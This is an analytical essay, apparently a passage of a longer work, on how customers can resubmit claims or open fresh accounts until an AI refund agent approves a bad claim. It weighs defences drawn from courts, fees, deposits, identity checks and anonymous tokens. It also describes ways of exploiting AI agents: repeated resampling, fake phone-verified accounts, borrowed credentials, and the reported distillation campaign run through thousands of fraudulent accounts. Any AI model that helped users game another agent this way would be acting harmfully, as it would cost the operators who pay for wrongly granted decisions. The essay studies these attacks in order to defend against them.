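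Enforcing the first random assignment has taken a great deal of work, whichever side wins. Almost three years passed between the dismissals and the sanctions, and Burke noted that four federal judges had spent an immense amount of time on the matter. Courts may accept that much effort in a dispute over a state law, but no shop could justify anything similar over a $60 refund.

### Why the first draw has to bind

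Random assignment keeps people from choosing their judge in advance, but judges still differ, so someone who can cancel a bad draw and take another still benefits. Courts therefore also need rules that hold people to the judge they drew. Courts send related cases to the same judge, dismiss some claims with prejudice and punish lawyers who manipulate the draw. Even nationwide random assignment, which the Klermans propose, would need such rules, because otherwise a plaintiff could drop the case and draw again from more than 600 judges.

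Every fresh run of an AI agent is already a random assignment, because the customer can't pick a lenient run in advance, so the operator gets this part of the court's protection without doing anything. But no rule makes the first answer count unless the operator adds one. Without that rule, a customer can open a new chat and try again, as a plaintiff could refile in a court that kept no records.

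Adding another random draw doesn't solve this. Suppose the imaginary refund shop uses two models and sends each new chat to one of them at random. The strict model never approves a bad claim, and the lenient one approves a given bad claim 10% of the time. On the first try, a bad claim has a 5% chance of approval, as before. The chance after more tries depends on whether the first draw sets the model for that chat alone or for later chats too.

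| What the first draw fixes | 1 try | 20 tries | 60 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so each try draws a model again | 5% | 64% | 95% |
| The model, which then gives a fresh answer each time | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| The answer | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If each try draws a new model at random, the shop does worse than if it sent every claim to the strict model, because a customer who draws the strict model can try again and get the lenient one. Keeping each customer with the first model they draw is like sending a refiled case back to the first judge. That usually works in court because the judge remembers the earlier ruling or can read it in the file, and has little reason to change it. But a model that isn't shown its earlier answer decides afresh, so a customer who drew the lenient model gets another 10% chance on every try.

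The chance stays at 5% only if the shop gives the same answer every time a claim is submitted. To do that, the shop has to recognize a repeated claim even when it comes from a new account. Courts have trouble recognizing repeated claims even with named parties and written complaints, as the Schedule A cases show. Courts use penalties as a backup, but these work on lawyers because lawyers have a license and a reputation to lose, and a throwaway account has neither.

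A shop that wants to give honest customers a second chance could allow one repeat and make the second answer final. The second answer can be as random as the first, because with two tries a bad claim's chance of approval would rise only from the original 5% to about 10%.

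## Filing fees and the cost of each try

Courts charge for every new case, and a customer who asks an AI agent again usually pays nothing. How large a charge has to be before it stops anyone depends on the three quantities from the refund example. One more try brings in the stake v with probability p, and it costs c whatever the answer, so on average it pays whenever

pv > c

If p is the same on every try, a refusal doesn't change this calculation. The customer can't recover what they have already spent, and the next try is worth as much as the last one was. So if the first try was worth making, the customer should keep trying until the agent approves.

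Let E be the expected gain from doing that. Each try costs c. With probability p it ends the search and brings in v, and otherwise the customer is back where they started:

E = −c + pv + (1 − p)E

Solving for E gives v − c/p, where 1/p is the average number of tries up to the first approval. In the imaginary shop, a bad claim takes 20 tries on average at one cent each, so the customer expects to gain $59.80 from a $60 refund. The expected gain falls to zero when a try costs pv, or $3, and above that price even the first try loses money on average.

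A price below $3 does little to stop bad claims from succeeding if p differs from claim to claim. In the earlier example, where half of bad claims have a 10% chance per try and the rest have none, customers who pay one cent a try stop after 61 refusals, and half of all bad claims succeed. At $1 a try they stop after 16 refusals, but 41% of bad claims still succeed, because most of the winnable ones have been won by then. A customer who knows that their kind of claim works one time in ten will pay up to $6 a try.

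### What a try costs a person

Filing a civil case in a US federal trial court now costs $411. Congress set $350 of this in *28 U.S.C. § 1914*, which also lets the Judicial Conference add fees. According to the Conference's *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*, its administrative fee rose from $55 to $61 on December 1, 2026, to keep up with inflation. The fee for docketing an appeal rose from $600 to $665 the same day.

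Under the stopping rule, $411 deters a litigant with a 5% chance per filing only if winning is worth less than $8,220. In larger cases, deterrence has to come mainly from other burdens. Somebody must prepare the complaint, although a refiled one takes much less effort than the original. Refiling also takes time, which matters to a plaintiff who wants an emergency order. Lawyers appear before the same judges for years, so a reputation for dodging them is damaging.

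The fee can even encourage a plaintiff to try for another judge, because a court charges once per case, however many defendants the case names. Suppose a Schedule A plaintiff with 100 online sellers on its list draws a judge who allows only one defendant per case. Suing the other 99 separately would cost $40,689 in filing fees. Refiling against all 99 together costs $411 each time. If half the judges accept large joint cases, the plaintiff will need two such filings on average, for a total of $822, or about one-fiftieth of the cost of suing separately.

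Asking by phone mainly takes time. If a customer values an hour at $20, nine minutes on hold cost $3, enough to make the bad refund claim unprofitable. At that rate, the traveler's half-hour calls cost $10 each. Companies mostly regard hold times as a failure of service, but the waits have probably discouraged a lot of repeated asking, along with many honest complaints.

The cost of each try, c, also includes the risk of losing something. A 1% chance per try of losing something worth $300, such as an account full of loyalty points, deters as much as a $3 fee. A customer who asks from a new account has no points to lose and risks only what the account cost to open.

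### The price of one model decision

A model decision costs so little that the operator may hardly notice repeated requests. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a typical support conversation used about 3,700 tokens. Its newer models split the same text into roughly 30% more tokens, or about 4,800. The table assumes 3,600 input tokens, which the model reads, and 1,200 output tokens, which it writes. The rates are those listed in Anthropic's *Pricing* in November 2026.

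| Model | Input / output, per million tokens | One decision | 60 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.1 cents | 6 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 1.9 cents | $1.15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 3.8 cents | $2.30 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 7.7 cents | $4.61 |

The split is a guess, and a real agent could use several times as many tokens. It might read a long refund policy or reason at length before deciding, and it has to reread the conversation with every new message. Discounts for repeated text offset part of this. With Opus 5.5, recently stored text, such as a policy that is the same in every chat, costs 5% of the normal input price. Even at ten times the table's figure, a decision by Opus 5.5 would cost 38 cents. At the table's price, one federal filing fee would pay for more than 10,000 decisions.

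The customer doesn't pay even that. Anthropic's *Customer support agent*, a guide for companies building a support chat, has the developer connect the chat to the company's own API key, and Anthropic bills usage to that key. The operator of a free support chat therefore pays for every try. If a bad claimant asks the imaginary shop's agent until it approves, the shop pays $60 for the refund and, on average, another 77 cents for the 20 decisions with Opus 5.5.

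Even a customer who had Haiku 5.5 write and send the claims would pay only about a tenth of a cent per try if it used a similar number of tokens. The one cent in the refund example is about ten times that. An operator who wants each try to cost $3 has to add nearly all of that amount.

### Flat fees and returnable deposits

The simplest way is to charge $3 for every claim. Unlike the other human defenses, a fee on each try works even if the shop doesn't know whether it has seen the customer before, because the fee is the same for new and old accounts.

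But honest customers pay the fee too. A good claim has a 90% chance of approval, so it takes 1.11 tries on average and costs its owner $3.33 in fees. Even if every bad claimant would keep asking until the agent paid when there was no fee, honest customers pay more in fees than the shop saves in refunds if fewer than about one claim in nineteen is bad. They would also resent paying to get their own money back, and consumer law may not allow the shop to charge them for it.

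A deposit is much easier on them. The customer puts down an amount D with each claim, and the shop returns it if the agent approves and keeps it if the agent refuses. Only refusals cost money, and a claim with approval chance p meets (1 − p)/p of them on average before it succeeds. The expected gain becomes

v − c/p − D(1 − p)/p

A customer with a bad claim therefore loses 19 deposits on average. The expected gain falls to zero at a deposit of about $3.15, so any larger deposit deters the claim. Good claims average only one refusal for every nine claims, so an honest customer loses about 35 cents on average. The deposit has to be slightly larger than the flat fee, but it costs an honest customer about a tenth as much.

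Both charges depend heavily on how often the agent wrongly approves a claim. The next table changes only the bad claim's p and keeps the $60 stake and the good claim's 90% chance.

| Bad claim's p | Flat fee needed | What it costs a good claim | Deposit needed | What it costs a good claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.60 | $0.67 | $0.60 | $0.07 |
| 5% | $3.00 | $3.33 | $3.15 | $0.35 |
| 20% | $12.00 | $13.33 | $14.99 | $1.67 |
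| 50% | $30.00 | $33.33 | $59.98 | $6.66 |

A charge works well against claims that are unlikely to succeed, but poorly against claims the agent could easily decide either way. If the agent approves a bad claim half the time, the shop has to demand a deposit as large as the refund. Making the agent more consistent lowers the charge needed, and an operator will probably find that easier than persuading customers to put down $60.

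A shop that keeps forfeited deposits earns $3.15 from each refusal, which gives it a reason to make the agent stricter. It could remove that motive by giving the deposits to charity. A harder problem arises when the agent misunderstands a valid claim in the same way every time. The customer then loses a deposit on each try and never gets the refund, so the shop would still need a person to review disputed refusals.

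The shop could also make the first try free and charge for each later one. Nine in ten honest customers would then pay nothing. This is close to how courts charge for an appeal, and it seems fairer than either charge above. But it only works if the shop can tell a second try from a first, because anyone who can open a new account gets another free try.

### Waiting times and computational puzzles

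An operator who doesn't want to handle money can make customers wait instead. Nine minutes in a queue used to take up $3 worth of a caller's time, because the caller had to stay on the line. Software can wait in sixty queues at once while its owner does something else. The delay is almost no burden to a shopper who uses it, but an honest customer with a simple problem has to sit through the wait or come back later.

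A delay still limits the number of tries if they must be made one at a time before a deadline. Suppose the shop accepts claims for 30 days after a purchase and takes three days to answer each one. A customer could then try ten times, which would give the bad claim a 40% chance of approval, compared with 95% after 60 tries. However, somebody with ten accounts could send ten claims on the first day and ten more on the fourth. The shop can hold them to one claim at a time only if it recognizes that the claims are for the same purchase.

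Computer scientists have tried requiring computing work instead of a fee, in schemes called proof-of-work. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first have to solve a moderately hard puzzle. The idea was that a few seconds of work would hardly bother an ordinary person but would make sending millions of messages impractical. The best-known version is Adam Back's hashcash. The sender's computer feeds the recipient's address, the time and a number into a hash function, which scrambles them into a fixed-length string. The computer keeps changing the number until the string begins with enough zeros. That takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. Because the puzzle includes the address and the time, the sender can't use one solution for many emails.

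Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, examined whether any puzzle difficulty could stop spammers without holding up legitimate senders. They estimated that running a PC cost about $1 a day and that advertisers could pay up to a tenth of a cent per email, so each puzzle had to take about 43 seconds. But spammers were already sending through hijacked machines, which cost them almost nothing. With a million of those machines, keeping spam down to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail required 346 seconds per email. Using records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, Laurie and Clayton found that the puzzles would have held up between 5% and 13% of legitimate senders at their busiest hours, depending on which limit applied.

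The puzzle suits refund claims even less than it suits spam. A spammer earned a fraction of a cent per message, so a cost that small mattered, but the shop needs each claim to cost $3. At Laurie and Clayton's estimate of $1 a day, a PC would have to work on the puzzle for three days per claim. Computing has become cheaper since 2004, so reaching $3 now takes more computation. An honest customer with an old phone would take longer than a shopper with a fast server, and a shopper using hijacked machines would pay nothing.

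Supporters of the idea answered that not everybody should face the same puzzle. Back suggested requiring a puzzle only for the first message between two people. Laurie, in the mailing-list post *3. Proof-of-work analysis* (2004), granted that this might change the numbers but objected that it would add many complications. Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, proposed giving a hard puzzle to new senders and those caught sending spam, and an easy one to senders with a clean record. Liu accepted Laurie and Clayton's figures for a uniform puzzle but argued that using two difficulty levels solves the problem they had found.

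The argument depends on who the newcomers are. Liu cites research by an anti-spam company that more than 95% of email from previously unseen addresses was malicious, so requiring a lot of computation from newcomers mostly burdened spammers. A shop's newcomers are mostly people who bought something, so the same requirement would mostly burden customers. The scheme also needs a record of each sender's past behavior, and hashcash had been attractive because it didn't need one.

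### Charging software for each request

Small online payments used to be impractical because a fixed card fee could exceed the payment itself. That has begun to change for software agents that act for a buyer. A standard called x402 lets a website charge for an ordinary web request. When an agent sends a request, the site replies with a price. The agent signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token tied to the dollar), and resends the request. The site checks the payment and answers. Coinbase developed the standard and handed it to a foundation that started work in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon (Linux Foundation, 2026).

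An operator could use this to charge for each decision. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (2026) describes a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets sellers set a price per request, up to $100. Cloudflare opened it on September 30 as a closed beta for US buyers and sellers. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's equivalent is generally available. The Block's *Mastercard opens early access to AI agent payments* (2026) reports that Mastercard's is still in a pilot.

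None of this requires the buyer to have an account. The search company Tavily sells searches over x402 to agents that have neither an account nor a key, and it returns the payment to the agent's wallet if the search fails on the company's side. A shop could use much the same mechanism to charge an anonymous agent a $3.15 deposit for each try and return it if the shop approves the claim. No company appears to have done this for refund decisions.

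Almost nobody pays that much yet. iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) reports that the analysis company Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments on one network, over 87% of them for 10 cents or less. A 10-cent charge would deter a $60 claim only if its chance of approval were below one in 600. These payments are for data and computing, at prices set to cover costs, so they are little evidence of what customers would accept as a deterrent.

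Some evidence suggests that customers dislike being asked to pay. According to Search Engine Journal, API2PDF, which sells document conversion through Cloudflare's service, found that requiring a credit card after the first month cut the share of users who became paying customers by more than half. Those users had chosen a commercial product. People making a claim over a broken kettle would presumably be less patient, and most of them don't have a stablecoin wallet.

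Anonymous payments also create trouble for sellers because they don't reveal the buyer's location. InfoQ points out that European sellers may need it to calculate sales tax. Visa says there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong when agents make thousands of them an hour. If an agent wrongly refused a claim and the shop kept the deposit, the customer would have to dispute both the refusal and the deposit with the shop.

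### When the stake is high

The fee needed to deter a shopper rises in proportion to the stake. With a 5% chance of success per try, it is $3 for a $60 refund, $300 for a $6,000 insurance claim and $50,000 for a decision worth a million dollars. Few institutions charge close to 5% of the stake. Gratiot County's *Civil Division Filing Fees* lists the fees of a local court in Michigan, which rise with the claim: $75 for claims between $1,750 and $10,000, and $160 for those between $10,000 and $25,000. For a $25,000 claim, the fee is 0.64% of the stake, so it deters only people whose chance of success per try is below 0.64%.

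The patent cases in Waco show how little a filing fee matters to a well-funded plaintiff. In Ganglmair and colleagues' model, having Judge Albright gave the plaintiff a 6% advantage, worth $60,000 in a million-dollar case. A plaintiff who had drawn another judge had an 11% chance of reaching him by filing again, so a new filing was worth about $6,600, or sixteen times the present filing fee.

Federal courts make one exception, charging an extra fee for suits over property that Cuba confiscated. That fee rose from $7,202 to $7,983 in December. Even with it, filing fees would deter a plaintiff with a 5% chance of winning only if the claim was worth less than about $170,000. The registration fee for the H-1B lottery has also risen, but a work visa can be worth far more to an employer than any fee the government is likely to charge for one entry.

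### Claimants who cannot pay

A fee high enough to stop a rich shopper will shut out poor people with good claims. When Congress raised the federal filing fee from $250 to $350 in 2006, Prison Legal News' *Federal Court Filing Fees Increased* called the cost too high for many prisoners. The $3 that a well-off customer would ignore can matter to somebody waiting for a $60 refund to buy groceries. A deposit is easier on that customer than a flat fee because it is usually returned, but they still have to find the money first, and one wrong refusal may leave them unable to afford another try.

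Courts answer this objection with fee waivers. A judge can let a person who can't pay proceed *in forma pauperis* ("in the manner of a poor person"). Anyone with this status is exempt from the administrative part of the filing fee, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York's *Notice Regarding Fee Changes* (2023). Prisoners get less relief. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana, they still owe $350 per complaint after a judge grants the status, according to that court's fee list.

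An online shop would have trouble copying this waiver, because a deposit works on anonymous customers only if nobody is exempt. To get a waiver, a litigant has to tell the court who they are and what they earn. If a shop waived its deposit for any account that claimed to be poor, shoppers who could afford the deposit would soon make the same claim, and checking would mean asking for proof of income over a $60 refund.

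## Identity checks and anonymous accounts

A shop can limit the number of tries instead of charging for them. Suppose the imaginary refund shop allows three tries per account. A bad claim then has a 14% chance of approval on one account, compared with 95% over sixty tries. But a customer who has used all three can open another account and get three more. The limit works only if getting a fresh identity (an account or name the shop can't connect to earlier ones) takes more money or effort than it is worth.

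The stopping rule for fees also gives the value of a fresh account. If each account comes with k tries, a bad claim succeeds on it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The customer should keep opening accounts as long as each one costs less than

[1 − (1 − p)^k] × (v − c/p)

The second factor is $59.80, the average amount a customer with a bad claim gains by asking until the agent approves. With three tries per account, multiplying the factors gives $8.53.

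| Tries per account | Good claims approved | Bad claims approved on one account | Account price that deters opening another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5% | $2.99 |
| 2 | 99% | 10% | $5.83 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 14% | $8.53 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 40% | $24.00 |

A stricter limit on tries works even when accounts are cheaper, but a shop that allows only one try turns away a tenth of its honest claimants. Even if accounts cost more than $8.53, customers can still use the three tries on the account they already have.

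### Sybil attacks

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), studied this in peer-to-peer systems, in which computers store files or do calculations for one another. Such a system may keep copies of a file on several machines in case one of them is faulty or hostile, but the copies give no protection if a single attacker controls all of those machines. Douceur proved that without a central authority to certify identities, an attacker can always get extra identities accepted, except under assumptions that no large network could meet.

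A service can check strangers without relying on an authority by making each of them solve a computational puzzle. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can then pose as ten participants. That limit holds only if everyone solves their puzzles at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to solve one puzzle after another under new names, indefinitely. A shop's customers sign up on different days, so a puzzle at registration can't cap the number of accounts per person. A nonrefundable fee for each account can limit the number, because a customer can't spend the same money twice.

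Participants could also vouch for each other. But if a newcomer needs, say, five participants to vouch for them, then five dishonest participants, or one attacker with five accounts, can admit as many false identities as they like. A shop that let existing customers invite new ones would have the same weakness.

Douceur also warned that some systems depend on an outside authority without making this explicit. A system that identifies machines by their network addresses relies on whoever hands out the addresses. Similarly, a shop that asks for a phone number relies on mobile carriers, some of which sell numbers to anyone.

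### The price of a fake account

Many websites ask new users to type in a code texted to their phone. Vendors with racks of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want extra accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), an index of these prices for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The average prices below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The last column shows the average amount a customer with a bad claim would spend on accounts before the refund agent approved it, which takes about seven accounts with three tries each.

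| Country of the phone number | One verification | Accounts for one bad refund |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $34.57 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $22.72 |
| United States | $0.26 | $1.82 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $0.70 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $0.56 |

None of these prices reaches $8.53, so a limit of three tries per account would not deter someone from making the bad claim in any of the five countries. A limit of one try would work in Japan and Australia, where a verification costs more than $2.99. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices there to expensive SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID, under which the carrier does part of the identity check for the shop.

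Prices also differ by platform, from an average of 8 cents for Meta and Shopify to $1.02 for WhatsApp. A vendor can recover the cost of a SIM card many times over by using it for hundreds of platforms.

The advertised price understates the real one because some verifications fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21% of the time and those from another more than 90%. The less reliable vendor probably used virtual numbers, which many platforms have learned to block. But even at a 21% success rate, an account at the average US price would cost about $1.24. A shop that asks only for an email address lacks the protection of phone verification.

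### Why new customers pay for cheap names

If the shop can't make accounts hard to get, it can make new ones less useful. It might hold a newcomer's refund for several weeks, or refuse instant refunds to anyone without a purchase history. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes this kind of distrust of newcomers with a game-theoretic model.

In every round of the game, players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get one point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, that player gains two points and the other loses one. Anyone can look up past behavior under any name, but players can take a new name for free. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players.

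If names were permanent, players could punish anybody who had cheated in the previous round. Nearly everyone would then cooperate and average one point per round. With free name changes, a cheat can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment. The only way to prevent this is to make life as a newcomer worse than life with a clean record. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who may cheat them. The average score falls to

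1 − α/(2 − α)

or about 0.95 if a tenth of the players are new in each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes. Players could try to spare newcomers unless somebody had cheated in the previous round, but in a large group somebody slips in almost every round. They therefore call distrust of newcomers an "inherent social cost" of easy name changes.

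The 5% loss in this example is for players who stay for ten rounds on average and are treated worse as newcomers only once. Many of a shop's customers buy a single item, so they would get the worse treatment and never the better treatment that follows. US accounts cost 26 cents, so the shop would have to make a new account worth about $8.27 less to someone with a bad claim, and most of the newcomers harmed by this would be honest. Some vendors also create accounts by hand and let them build up a history, so a shop that trusts older accounts will trust some fakes too.

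### The visa lottery

The H-1B lottery shows how much can change when an institution counts people instead of applications. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) holds a round for each fiscal year. The 2025 round, which took place in March 2024, was the first in which it drew workers instead of registrations. USCIS's *H-1B Electronic Registration Process* gives these figures:

| Fiscal year | Eligible registrations | For workers registered more than once | Share |
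|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 269,424 | 28,125 | 10% |
| 2022 | 301,447 | 90,143 | 30% |
| 2023 | 474,421 | 165,180 | 35% |
| 2024 | 758,994 | 408,891 | 54% |
| 2025 | 470,342 | 47,314 | 10% |
| 2026 | 343,981 | 7,828 | 2% |

In the 2024 round, roughly 96,000 workers had more than one registration, and they averaged over four each. USCIS selected about a quarter of all registrations that year. If each registration had an independent 25% chance of selection, a worker with four had a 68% chance of being selected at least once.

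In the first round under the new rule, registrations for workers who had more than one fell by 88%. The number of workers hardly changed, from about 446,000 in the 2024 round to 442,000 in the next (USCIS, 2024), so the drop came from fewer registrations per worker.

The registration fee can't explain that drop, because employers still paid $10 per registration in the 2025 round. The fee rose to $215 for the 2026 round, which may explain part of the second fall, from 47,314 to 7,828, especially since the number of workers also fell by almost a quarter.

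Fraud investigations are another likely cause. Each employer has to declare, under penalty of perjury, that it didn't work with others to improve a worker's chances unfairly. After the 2023 and 2024 rounds, USCIS investigated suspicious registrations, denied or revoked visa petitions and referred cases for prosecution. It also noticed that employers selected in the 2024 round filed fewer petitions than before, and the rule change came too late to have caused that drop. The figures don't show how much each measure contributed in 2025. The new rule probably had a larger effect, because it removed the benefit of an extra registration even for employers who didn't fear an investigation.

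Counting by passport works well here because USCIS requires the document that the worker intends to use to enter the United States. A registration under an invented number is therefore useless even if it wins. A worker with two nationalities might try to be registered under both passports, but the rules allow only one. USCIS's *FY 2027 H-1B Cap Initial Registration Period Opens on March 4* (2026) describes a new draw that favors higher-skilled and higher-paid workers, but each worker still counts once and the fee is still $215.

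### What a ban can take away

USCIS could investigate because every registration named an employer and a worker. Penalties generally require someone who can still be found and punished later, such as a licensed lawyer.

The owner of a banned throwaway account loses only its purchase price. If the shop bans every account after one refusal, a customer with a bad claim pays 26 cents, at the US price, for a try worth $3.

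Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) illustrates how many accounts a determined user can run. The company attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three AI developers, which had used them to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude, or nearly 700 per account. One reseller of access ran over 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. These businesses had far more at stake than a refund, so the case doesn't show how many ordinary customers would open extra accounts.

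### Document checks at AI companies

Some AI companies now ask certain users to prove who they are. In June, PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was preparing such checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the checks apply to a few uses so far. Users have to photograph a physical government ID and may also have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, keeps the images.

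OpenAI has a similar check that explicitly limits accounts. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, one person can verify only one account or organization, and OpenAI may block anyone who attempts more. The rule used to be looser. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that the same ID could verify another organization after 90 days, which would have allowed about four a year.

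OpenAI, however, no longer requires a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, according to its *What does phone verification look like?*, though a developer still needs one for a first API key. The developer check has a weakness, because vendors sell phone verifications for OpenAI and other platforms, according to COTSI's *Methodology*. OpenAI, which serves hundreds of millions of people, evidently finds strict checks worthwhile only for some kinds of access.

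None of this helps the refund shop, because its agent runs on the shop's own API key. Anthropic or OpenAI might verify the shop owner's identity, but neither has contact with the customer asking for a refund. The shop would have to check its customers itself. Many would object to sending a passport photo to get $60 back, and the shop would have to protect the photos or pay a contractor to do so.

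### Counting people without knowing who they are

A shop can enforce a limit without knowing a customer's name, as long as it can tell whether she has any tries left. Friedman and Resnick suggested doing this with an anonymous identifier that each person can get only once for a given community or service. In their illustration, a customer writes an invented name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. A trusted office checks that she hasn't asked before, then signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the office's signature onto the letter, which gives her a signed pseudonym that the office has never seen.

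Computers can do the same with a blind signature. The customer's device hides the new identifier by multiplying it by a random number. The office signs the result, and the device then removes the random number, which leaves the signature valid.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a proposal for distinguishing people from AI systems online. A personhood credential reveals only that its holder is a real person. The issuer, which might be a government, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service. A shop would see the same pseudonym each time a customer returned, so it could count the customer's tries and enforce a ban. Two shops couldn't link their pseudonyms for the same customer, even with the issuer's help.

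The limit weakens if a shop accepts several issuers, because "one per person" applies to each issuer separately. A customer with credentials from five issuers would have 15 tries instead of three, and a bad claim would have a 54% chance of approval. Adler and colleagues favor having several issuers so that people have a choice and no single issuer becomes too powerful. A shop that follows this advice may have to accept weaker protection.

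### Anonymous tokens with a limit

A pseudonym still lets the shop connect all of a customer's visits with one another. Cryptographers have found ways to limit tries without even that link. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, describe a standard method called k-times anonymous authentication. Each person registers once and receives a secret key. For every try, the person's device computes a code

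h = PRF(t, counter ‖ key)

where t is the current time period and the counter numbers the tries within it. PRF stands for pseudorandom function. The same inputs always give the same code, but without the key nobody can see any connection between two codes.

The device also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the key belongs to a registered person and that the counter is below the limit. The proof reveals nothing else. The shop accepts the try if the proof is valid and the shop hasn't seen the code before in that period. With a limit of three, the counter can only be 0, 1 or 2, so each customer has exactly three possible codes per period. A fourth try would repeat one of them, and the shop would refuse it. The shop can therefore enforce the limit while customers stay anonymous, because it can't tell whether three codes came from one customer or from three different ones.

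Checking these proofs takes a lot of computing. Akama and colleagues' system, STAR, avoids this by doing the checks in a protected part of the server's processor that the server's operator can't read. It handles about 13,900 requests per second on one processor core. They mention a possible use in AI services for sensitive subjects such as health, where the operator needs to limit requests but shouldn't track the people making them. Their security proof assumes that nobody breaks into the protected hardware.

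STAR limits tries per registration. It relies on a separate identity check to stop one person from registering twice, so Douceur's central authority is still necessary. STAR improves on this arrangement by having the authority check a person once, without learning what they do afterwards.

The European Union may soon provide such an authority. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet, due by December 2026, with identification data unique to each person. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, proposes to base anonymous tokens on it. An issuer checks the wallet and blindly signs a fixed number of tokens for each period. When the person visits a website, their browser hands over a token, and the site learns only that a trusted issuer signed it. The number of visits that one person can make to a site in a period is at most

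k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ

where each k is the number of tokens that one of the site's accepted issuers gives out per person.

Each of Porcelli's tokens opens a browsing session, during which a customer could ask the agent many times, so a shop would need to require one token per try. The allowance also renews, so if customers get three tokens a month and have 30 days to make a claim, most of them can use tokens from two different months. Six tries would give a bad claim a 26% chance of being approved.

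Current identity wallets can't enforce a limit on tokens per person. The wallet shows the issuer a pseudonym, and the issuer counts tokens against it, but the user can delete that pseudonym, create another, and collect a full set of tokens again. The EU's technical framework calls for a pseudonym with a built-in limit, which the current design doesn't support. Porcelli, an independent researcher, acknowledges that until it does, the limit applies to each pseudonym rather than each person.

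Tokens also put the shop at a disadvantage because, unlike a fixed pseudonym, they don't let it connect a customer's tries. The shop therefore can't look up an earlier refusal or ban someone who submits forged receipts, and can only wait for the customer's tokens to run out.

### People without papers and people under watch

Each of these schemes first requires customers to prove that they are distinct people, and some honest customers can't. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries it supports. Both OpenAI and Anthropic reject expired documents and mobile driver's licenses. OpenAI lets people who fail the check keep the access they already had, but a customer who can't claim a refund because they failed a shop's check loses money the shop owes them. Adler and colleagues list fair access among the main risks of personhood credentials. A shop could send people without a credential to a human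 reviewer, which would be slower but wouldn't shut them out.

Privacy is a concern even for people who have the right papers. In US states that require websites to check visitors' ages, one company serves over 60% of the sites that comply, according to research Porcelli cites. It often collects face photos, government IDs and the name of the site. An anonymous token reveals much less, but the site still sees the visitor's network address. If an issuer and a site cooperate, they may be able to guess who someone is when a visit comes right after the person collects new tokens. A government that runs the issuer can find out who holds tokens and how often they get more, but not which sites they visit. It can also cut a person off by revoking their identity data.

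These risks matter more when people ask an AI agent about a medical condition or an immigration problem than when they ask for a refund. With a refund, the risks may seem remote because the shop usually has the customer's address already.

### Borrowed tries

A customer who has no tries left can use someone else's. A household of four, with three tries each, has a 46% chance of getting a bad claim approved. Strangers might also rent out their tries. Porcelli describes this happening with Idena, a system that tested people online at the same time to verify that each was a distinct person. Some participants then rented their accounts to "puppeteers".

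Three tries are worth up to $8.53 to a shopper, but somebody who never buys from the shop has no use for them and might rent them out for much less. The same person could rent out tries at hundreds of shops, much as a vendor uses one SIM card for hundreds of platforms. Personhood credentials would still make shopping harder, because a vendor would need real people instead of more SIM cards. Sixty tries would require twenty people, each willing to risk their credential.

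Software agents that act for many people make it even harder to count each person's tries. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a credential can prove which program is running without showing which person it acts for. Suppose a service files refund claims with a shop for 10,000 customers. If the shop allows the service three tries in total, it turns away almost all of them, but if it sets no limit, one customer can have the service ask sixty times.

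The shop could require the service to present a token from the customer behind each claim. Porcelli's design allows this because a program may spend its owner's tokens and is then treated as the owner. But the service would then hold up to 30,000 tokens, most of them from people with nothing to claim. It could spend those unused tokens on customers whose claims the agent had refused, and the shop would see only valid tokens.

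## Record linkage and account-level logging

A customer who buys or borrows extra accounts can get past any limit on tries per account, but the shop may still notice that two of those accounts have sent the same claim. Doctors and pharmacists already use shared records in a similar way for opioids. Nearly every US state runs a prescription drug monitoring program, a database in which pharmacies report the opioids and other controlled drugs they dispense. A doctor can look up a patient there and see what other doctors have prescribed.

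Records can stop a person from shopping for a favorable decision only if someone logs each attempt and links the attempts made by the same person, and the next decision-maker checks the linked records before deciding.

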